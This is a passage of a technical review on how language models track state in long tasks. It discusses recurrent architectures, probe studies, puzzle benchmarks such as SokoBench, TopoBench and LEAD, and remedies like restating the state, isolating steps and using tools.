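Recurrent models avoid some of these problems because they carry a state forward and update it at each step. The classic example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network from 1997 that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each new state depends on the previous one, so the number of successive calculations grows with the length of the input.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, conjectures that a model with a fixed number of layers $L$ breaks down once a task needs more than $c \cdot L$ successive operations, where $c$ depends on the model and the task. One test used programs with forward jumps, in which a model can't tell whether an instruction will run until it has worked out the one before. In another, the model had to work out a position in a maze when some moves were missing from the input. A one-layer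 LSTM solved much longer problems than the transformers did. Keiblinger accepts that a chain of thought can store the state in text, but argues that a model must still combine a long series of observations correctly when it acts.

The LSTM also handled longer sequences better in the experiments by Zhang, Du and colleagues. After training on sequences of up to 20 updates, it was perfect at length 30, while the transformer with written states failed completely. In a different test, the models trained on sequences that each used only one kind of update and then had to handle a mixture. The transformer succeeded and the LSTM failed, so a model that can carry a state forward has not necessarily learned a general rule.

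Some newer language models combine recurrence with fast training. Gated DeltaNet, for instance, keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its memory and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The key $k_t$ determines which part of the memory to change, and $v_t$ is the new value. $\beta_t$ sets how far the new value replaces the old one, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the whole memory the model keeps. If the model learns suitable keys, "x = 2" can overwrite "x = 4" in memory, whereas a transformer keeps both in its cache and has to attend to the later one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that models with recurrent parts handled the three easier types of change on sequences much longer than those they had trained on, but had limited success on the hardest type.

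The most direct measurements of whether a recurrent state stays readable come from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles without writing text. It has two hidden states for each grid cell, a high-level one $z_H$ and a low-level one $z_L$, and refines them over 16 rounds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that a transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a recurrent one of the same size solved 51.4%.

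The same study trained probes on these states, pooling solved and failed puzzles. The table shows the accuracy in the first and last rounds of probes for fixed facts about the input and of one probe for the solution.

| Fact | State | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: digit in a cell | High-level | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Sudoku: whether the puzzle gave the digit | High-level | 99.6% | 97.2% |
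| Maze: whether a cell is a wall | High-level | 100% | 100% |
| ARC: input colour | High-level | 91.5% | 81.4% |
| ARC: input colour | Low-level | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ARC: output colour | High-level | 81.2% | 88.6% |

ARC is a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a coloured grid.

The Sudoku and maze facts stayed readable while HRM worked out its solution, unlike the map in GPT-OSS-20B. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. HRM adds the original input again at every low-level update, so it doesn't have to retain the puzzle from earlier updates. The probes also read each cell's own hidden states, which is more like reading the goal's location at the G token than at the end of a chain of thought.

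High probe accuracy also does not mean that the model used the information the probes decoded. Removing the directions used by the probes changed the model's answers about as little as removing random directions. But replacing the whole high-level state in the last round with one from another Sudoku lowered the share of correct cells by 66.7 percentage points. The answers therefore depended on the state as a whole, but the probes had not identified which parts of it mattered.

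On ARC, the input colours faded from the high-level state as the output colours became easier to read there, but the low-level state kept the input colours almost perfectly.

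## Does losing the state cause errors, and what prevents them?

A wrong state can cause errors. A reasoning model solved fewer puzzles after researchers put false positions or illegal moves into a partial solution. But models also make mistakes when the correct state appears right before their answer, so keeping the state available prevents only some errors.

A mistake in the chain of thought doesn't directly show what the hidden states represented. Suppose the chain places the agent at (1,2) when it should be at (1,1). The hidden states may still have represented (1,1), as in the cases where a probe could read the right answer although the model gave a wrong one. Or the model may have misread the maze at the start and never had the correct position. Puzzle benchmarks record only the text, so they can't distinguish these cases from one where the model had the correct position and later lost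 it.

### Mistakes in long solutions

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning models on long plans that involve almost no choices. It reduces Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goals, to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The solution is a single direction, such as "right", repeated the correct number of times.

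The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025, so newer models may do better. Accuracy fell consistently once a plan needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors, which had up to 100 cells. Monti and colleagues think the models mainly miscounted, as a small risk of error at each cell added up along the corridor. On long corridors, they also often repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens.

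The miscounting may have begun when the models read the map, before they had any state to lose. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and a planning program then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The planner nearly always ran, but the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although both need the same number of moves.

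In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of confusion during reasoning. They asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from 2025, to solve the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, the shortest solution takes 127 moves. At move 90, the model stopped to check whether its solution was optimal and spent about 2,400 tokens on three alternatives, including moving disk 1 to peg A. When it resumed, it wrote that peg A had earlier held disks 7, 4 and 1, which was true only in that imagined alternative. Soon afterwards, it tried to move disk 3 from under disk 2.

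Srivastava and colleagues say the first 89 moves were correct, but that can't be right if the printed positions are accurate. The shortest solution moves disk 7 only once, at move 64, yet the trace still has it on its starting peg at move 90. Either the model had gone wrong much earlier or the printed trace contains a mistake, so we can't tell from this example when the confusion began.

They also examined 500 failed solutions by reasoning models and found that 87.6% of attempts at self-correction introduced a new error. This figure probably overstates the danger, because the sample excluded solutions that the model repaired successfully. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the mathematics problems they studied, a small reasoning model rarely abandoned a correct answer when it kept reasoning.

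### Which mistakes matter

Researchers have to introduce mistakes deliberately to find out which ones cause failures. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did this with grid puzzles whose solutions depend on the whole board. In Bridges, for instance, the solver connects numbered islands so that each island has as many bridges as its number and all the islands form one network. In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the number visible from each edge, sometimes through mirrors, matches a clue.

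The benchmark has 900 puzzles from six families at three levels of difficulty. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5-mini did best on the hard puzzles, solving 24%. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10%. Both models date from 2025.

Maniparambil and colleagues collected 750 chains of thought from DeepSeek V3.2 on five of the families and had GPT-5-mini label each chain with up to three of eleven types of behaviour. Among the 455 chains that ended in a wrong answer, the most common label was "explicit surrender" (76%), in which the model gives up or asks for a solver. Every chain with this label was at least 22,000 tokens long, so the model probably gave up because of earlier trouble.

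Another common label, "representation drift", appeared on 33% of failed chains. GPT-5-mini assigned it from the text, so despite its name, it is not a finding about hidden states.

The researchers tested four other types of mistake by inserting each into about the first 15% of a correct solution and asking DeepSeek V3.2 to continue from there. They used 300 puzzles from each of two families. The table shows how often each mistake occurred in the failed chains and how many percentage points accuracy changed when the researchers inserted it.

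| Mistake | Share of failed chains | Effect on Bridges | Effect on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment: following a wrong path for at least three steps | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Constraint forgetting: making a move that breaks the rules | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| State-tracking failure: giving a board that doesn't match the moves so far | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning: trying nearly the same moves again | 33% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

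The 20.8 figure comes from the paper's results, but its introduction gives about 11 points for the same test. The effect of state-tracking failure on Bridges was borderline.

False states therefore do cause errors, but a mistake's frequency is a poor guide to its harm. Illegal moves were harmful despite being rare, while repeated reasoning was common but harmless. The researchers suggest that a false board is sometimes easier to repair than an illegal move because the model can check the board against the list of moves, which is still correct. After an illegal move, the board and the list match, so the model would have to check the rules to notice the problem.

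A model's own mistakes may have different effects, because the inserted mistakes were part of a solution that the model had reason to treat as correct. The researchers also tested only one model. The experiment changes the text, so it can't show what happens when a hidden state fades while the text stays correct.

### Reading the board or reasoning about it

A model that breaks a rule may have reasoned badly or failed to work out from the grid what the rule requires. Maniparambil and colleagues first tested which explanation was right by changing how they presented the puzzles. In an ordinary text grid, one token can cover parts of two neighbouring cells, so rows of equal length can take different numbers of tokens. They replaced the symbols with numbers separated by commas, which gave a more regular pattern.

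Changing the format raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Bridges from 74.0% to 91.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 95.3%, averaged over the three levels. The rules and the puzzles were the same, so the original format must have caused some of the earlier failures. But the same change lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on Undead from 44% to 18%, so it does not help on every type of puzzle.

The second test separated reading the puzzle from keeping track of its state. DeepSeek V3.2 received 50 hard Bridges puzzles in the original format, along with a program that applied its moves to a board. In one condition, the model could also request a summary of the current state, including how many bridges each island still needed. In another, it had further tools that listed an island's neighbours and showed which islands were already connected. None of these tools suggested a move.

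| Tools | Puzzles solved | Answers with a valid board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Moves and state summary | 46% | 100% |
| All structured information | 50% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. The chains without tools give some support to this view. The model usually labelled the islands and wrote equations for the bridges first, then worked from those without redrawing the grid. A copying error at that stage would lead to a wrong answer even if the later reasoning was sound.

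The results support the second half of the conclusion less strongly. With all the tools, the model had an accurate board and a list of the relevant constraints, but it still failed on half of the puzzles. The tools eliminated 25 invalid answers but produced only five more correct ones, a gain that could be chance in a sample of 50. Poor tracking of the board therefore explains some of the failures, but the model also had difficulty choosing the right moves.

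### Why a readable state is not enough

Mouseli and Moayedi tested more directly whether a readable state leads to correct behaviour. In their file-locking task from October 2026, described earlier, an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They took 400 saved situations for each of two models and, just before the agent's next command, inserted either nothing, an accurate table of every file's lock status and location, or the model's own reasoning.

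They then measured how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule, and whether the model could answer a question about each file's lock. They scored the answers as an AUC by comparing the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked". Readability here therefore means that the lock's state can be read from the model's own answers, not from a probe.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: AUC | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: AUC | Qwen3.5-9B: violations |
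|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 21 of 43 (49%) | 0.76 | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Accurate table | 1.00 | 32 of 101 (32%) | 1.00 | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Own reasoning | 0.94 | 3 of 52 (6%) | 0.79 | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table of locks made the state almost perfectly readable, yet the models still often tried to move files it listed as locked. The table helped less than the percentages suggest, because it also made the models act more often. With it, Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many attempts and committed more violations in total.

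Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning had the opposite effect. It made the state only slightly more readable but nearly eliminated violations. The model's ability to report the locks therefore poorly predicted how it would act.

The content of the reasoning mattered. A string of dots as long as the model's own reasoning left the violation rates almost unchanged. When Qwen3-8B received reasoning written for a different situation, it broke the rule in 23 of 28 attempts.

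In ordinary runs without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 112 times with log files. In 106 of these cases, the last explicit statement about the file was that it was locked, and nothing had changed since, so these violations did not come from losing track of a change. In the saved situations, the model could answer questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly.

One reason is that answering a question and choosing a command draw on different parts of the prompt. The researchers ran the model on a version of the history in which a file was unlocked, and replaced some hidden states with those from a version in which it was locked. In the middle layers, the model's answer about the lock depended mostly on hidden states at the question, while its command depended much more on the earlier history. A question can therefore lead the model to gather information it would not otherwise use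 when choosing a command.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* describes a related problem. The researchers placed unrelated words on a grid the models weren't shown, then gave the models a long sequence in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models' hidden states came to reflect the layout, with neighbouring words represented closer together.

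Open-weight models could then continue the sequence with a valid neighbour. But they did much worse when the researchers put the sequence in a user's message and asked for the next word, which placed a few formatting tokens between the sequence and the answer. The layout was equally clear in the hidden states in both cases. The researchers call such a representation "inert", meaning that someone can decode it but the model does not use it for the task.

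A harder test required the models to infer a rule, such as "two steps down", from examples and apply it to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, the open-weight models reached about 40% accuracy. When the prompt gave the coordinates of each word, some exceeded 75%, and two Gemini 2.5 reasoning models from 2025 became nearly perfect. These models could work out the rule but had trouble applying it when they had to infer the grid. In the open-weight models, the words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the examples, where the models needed it, than in the original sequence.

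Explicit coordinates helped more than the table of locks did, probably because the model has less left to do once it has the coordinates. It only has to look up a position and apply a simple rule. With the locks, it also has to decide which file to handle and whether the rule allows the command. Mouseli and Moayedi turned reasoning off when they supplied the table, so an accurate table might help more if the model could reason about it before acting.

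### What each remedy changes

The main remedies differ in how much of the tracking they leave to the model.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the state | Adds a recent copy to the text | Keep the copy up to date and use it |
| Restart from a compact state | Removes most of the earlier text | Pass on a correct state and carry out several steps |
| Isolate each step | Gives every step a fresh prompt with only the current state | Get each update right the first time |
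| Use a tool | Moves the state into a program | Describe the problem correctly and choose what to do |

**Restating the state** is simple, but the copy becomes outdated when the situation changes. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and added an event that locked it. Without new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 10 cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. With both the notes and new reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In a repeat of the experiment, numbering the events so that the model could tell them apart reduced these mistakes from 26 to 13.

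Keeping earlier reasoning reduced rule violations more in long episodes than in shorter ones. Over 16 turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 28.5% of its attempts when it did not reason, in 4.6% when it reasoned at every turn but lost its earlier reasoning, and in 1.7% when it kept all of it. In the shorter episodes, keeping the reasoning made little difference to violations but cut new reasoning from about 8,300 to 3,600 characters per turn. It also makes prompts longer.

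The form of the copy may matter too. When Maniparambil and colleagues let DeepSeek V3.2 print the current grid as well as request a summary, it printed the grid about eight times per puzzle and solved 42% of the puzzles instead of 46%. The difference is only two puzzles, but there was no sign that seeing the grid again helped.

**Restarting from a compact state** removes old text that could distract the model. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared this with isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces have to swap sides on a row of $2n+1$ cells, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 for $n=13$. The prompt explained the best strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

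In the restart condition, a model completed as many moves as it could, and the researchers then put the resulting board in a new prompt. Restarting generally worked less well than giving every move its own prompt, which suggests that dividing up the task has benefits beyond a shorter context. But GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, did better with restarts on larger puzzles, probably because it could begin at an easy position and continue through a hard one.

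**Isolating each step** prevents old reasoning from interfering with the next move. It works best when every step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completely solving a very large Tower of Hanoi puzzle by having models vote on each move until one answer had a sufficient lead. One difficult step took 18 votes.

A model that sees only the current state can't discover that an earlier step was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Without recovery, a run's chance of success is the product of the success rates of its steps, so a single hard step can make most runs fail.

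Voting helps if errors are rare at every step, but it can make results worse if errors are concentrated in one step. Suppose a model makes no errors on 194 of the 195 moves and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the remaining move. Without voting, it succeeds in 40% of runs. If the majority of 99 votes decides each move, it succeeds in only about 2%.

Checkers Jumping had hard steps of this kind. The models usually chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, often with one piece too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. The correct board was in the prompt, so the models can't have made these errors by losing track of it over a long chain. The errors resemble the miscounted corridors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces or cells might prevent them.

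Their own remedy, LEAD, keeps some of the surrounding steps. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves ahead, starting from both the current board and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts the rest as votes until one answer leads by three.

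This helps because a model can be more likely to get a hard step right if it starts from an earlier one. With $n=15$, GPT-5.2 got one step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two steps earlier. The next table gives success rates and the average number of tokens per solution, in millions.

| Method | o4-mini, $n=12$ | o4-mini, $n=13$ | GPT-5.2, $n=15$ | GPT-5.2, $n=17$ |
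|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated steps | 0% (0.4) | 0% (0.5) | 0% (0.4) | 0% (0.6) |
| Isolated steps with voting | 16% (1.3) | 0% (1.5) | 0% (1.4) | 0% (2.1) |
| LEAD | 56% (5.6) | 76% (7.0) | 100% (7.8) | 80% (43.5) |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles with $n=15$ or $n=17$ but 96% of those with $n=16$, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. They seem to depend on whether a puzzle contains a position that the model consistently gets wrong.

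LEAD uses four to six times as many tokens as voting in the first three of these cases and about 21 times as many in the last. It also never revises a move after accepting it, so it can recover from an error only before then. If all the first replies agree on the same wrong move, the error is permanent.

**Handing the tracking to a tool** means the model doesn't have to maintain the state in text, but the model can still misuse the tool. In the corridor experiment, GPT-5-mini gave the planner a map of the wrong length. In the Bridges experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 had an accurate board and still chose wrong moves. In the MD5 calculation described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B had tools for all the arithmetic but sometimes skipped rounds or passed on numbers in the wrong order.

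Tools help more when they can solve the problem as well as store the state. Srivastava and colleagues found that, without tools, overall accuracy on their 2025 benchmark was 16.8% lower for GPT-5 and 44.0% lower for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The tools included code execution and solvers, which can find an answer themselves, so these figures do not measure the benefit of better tracking alone.
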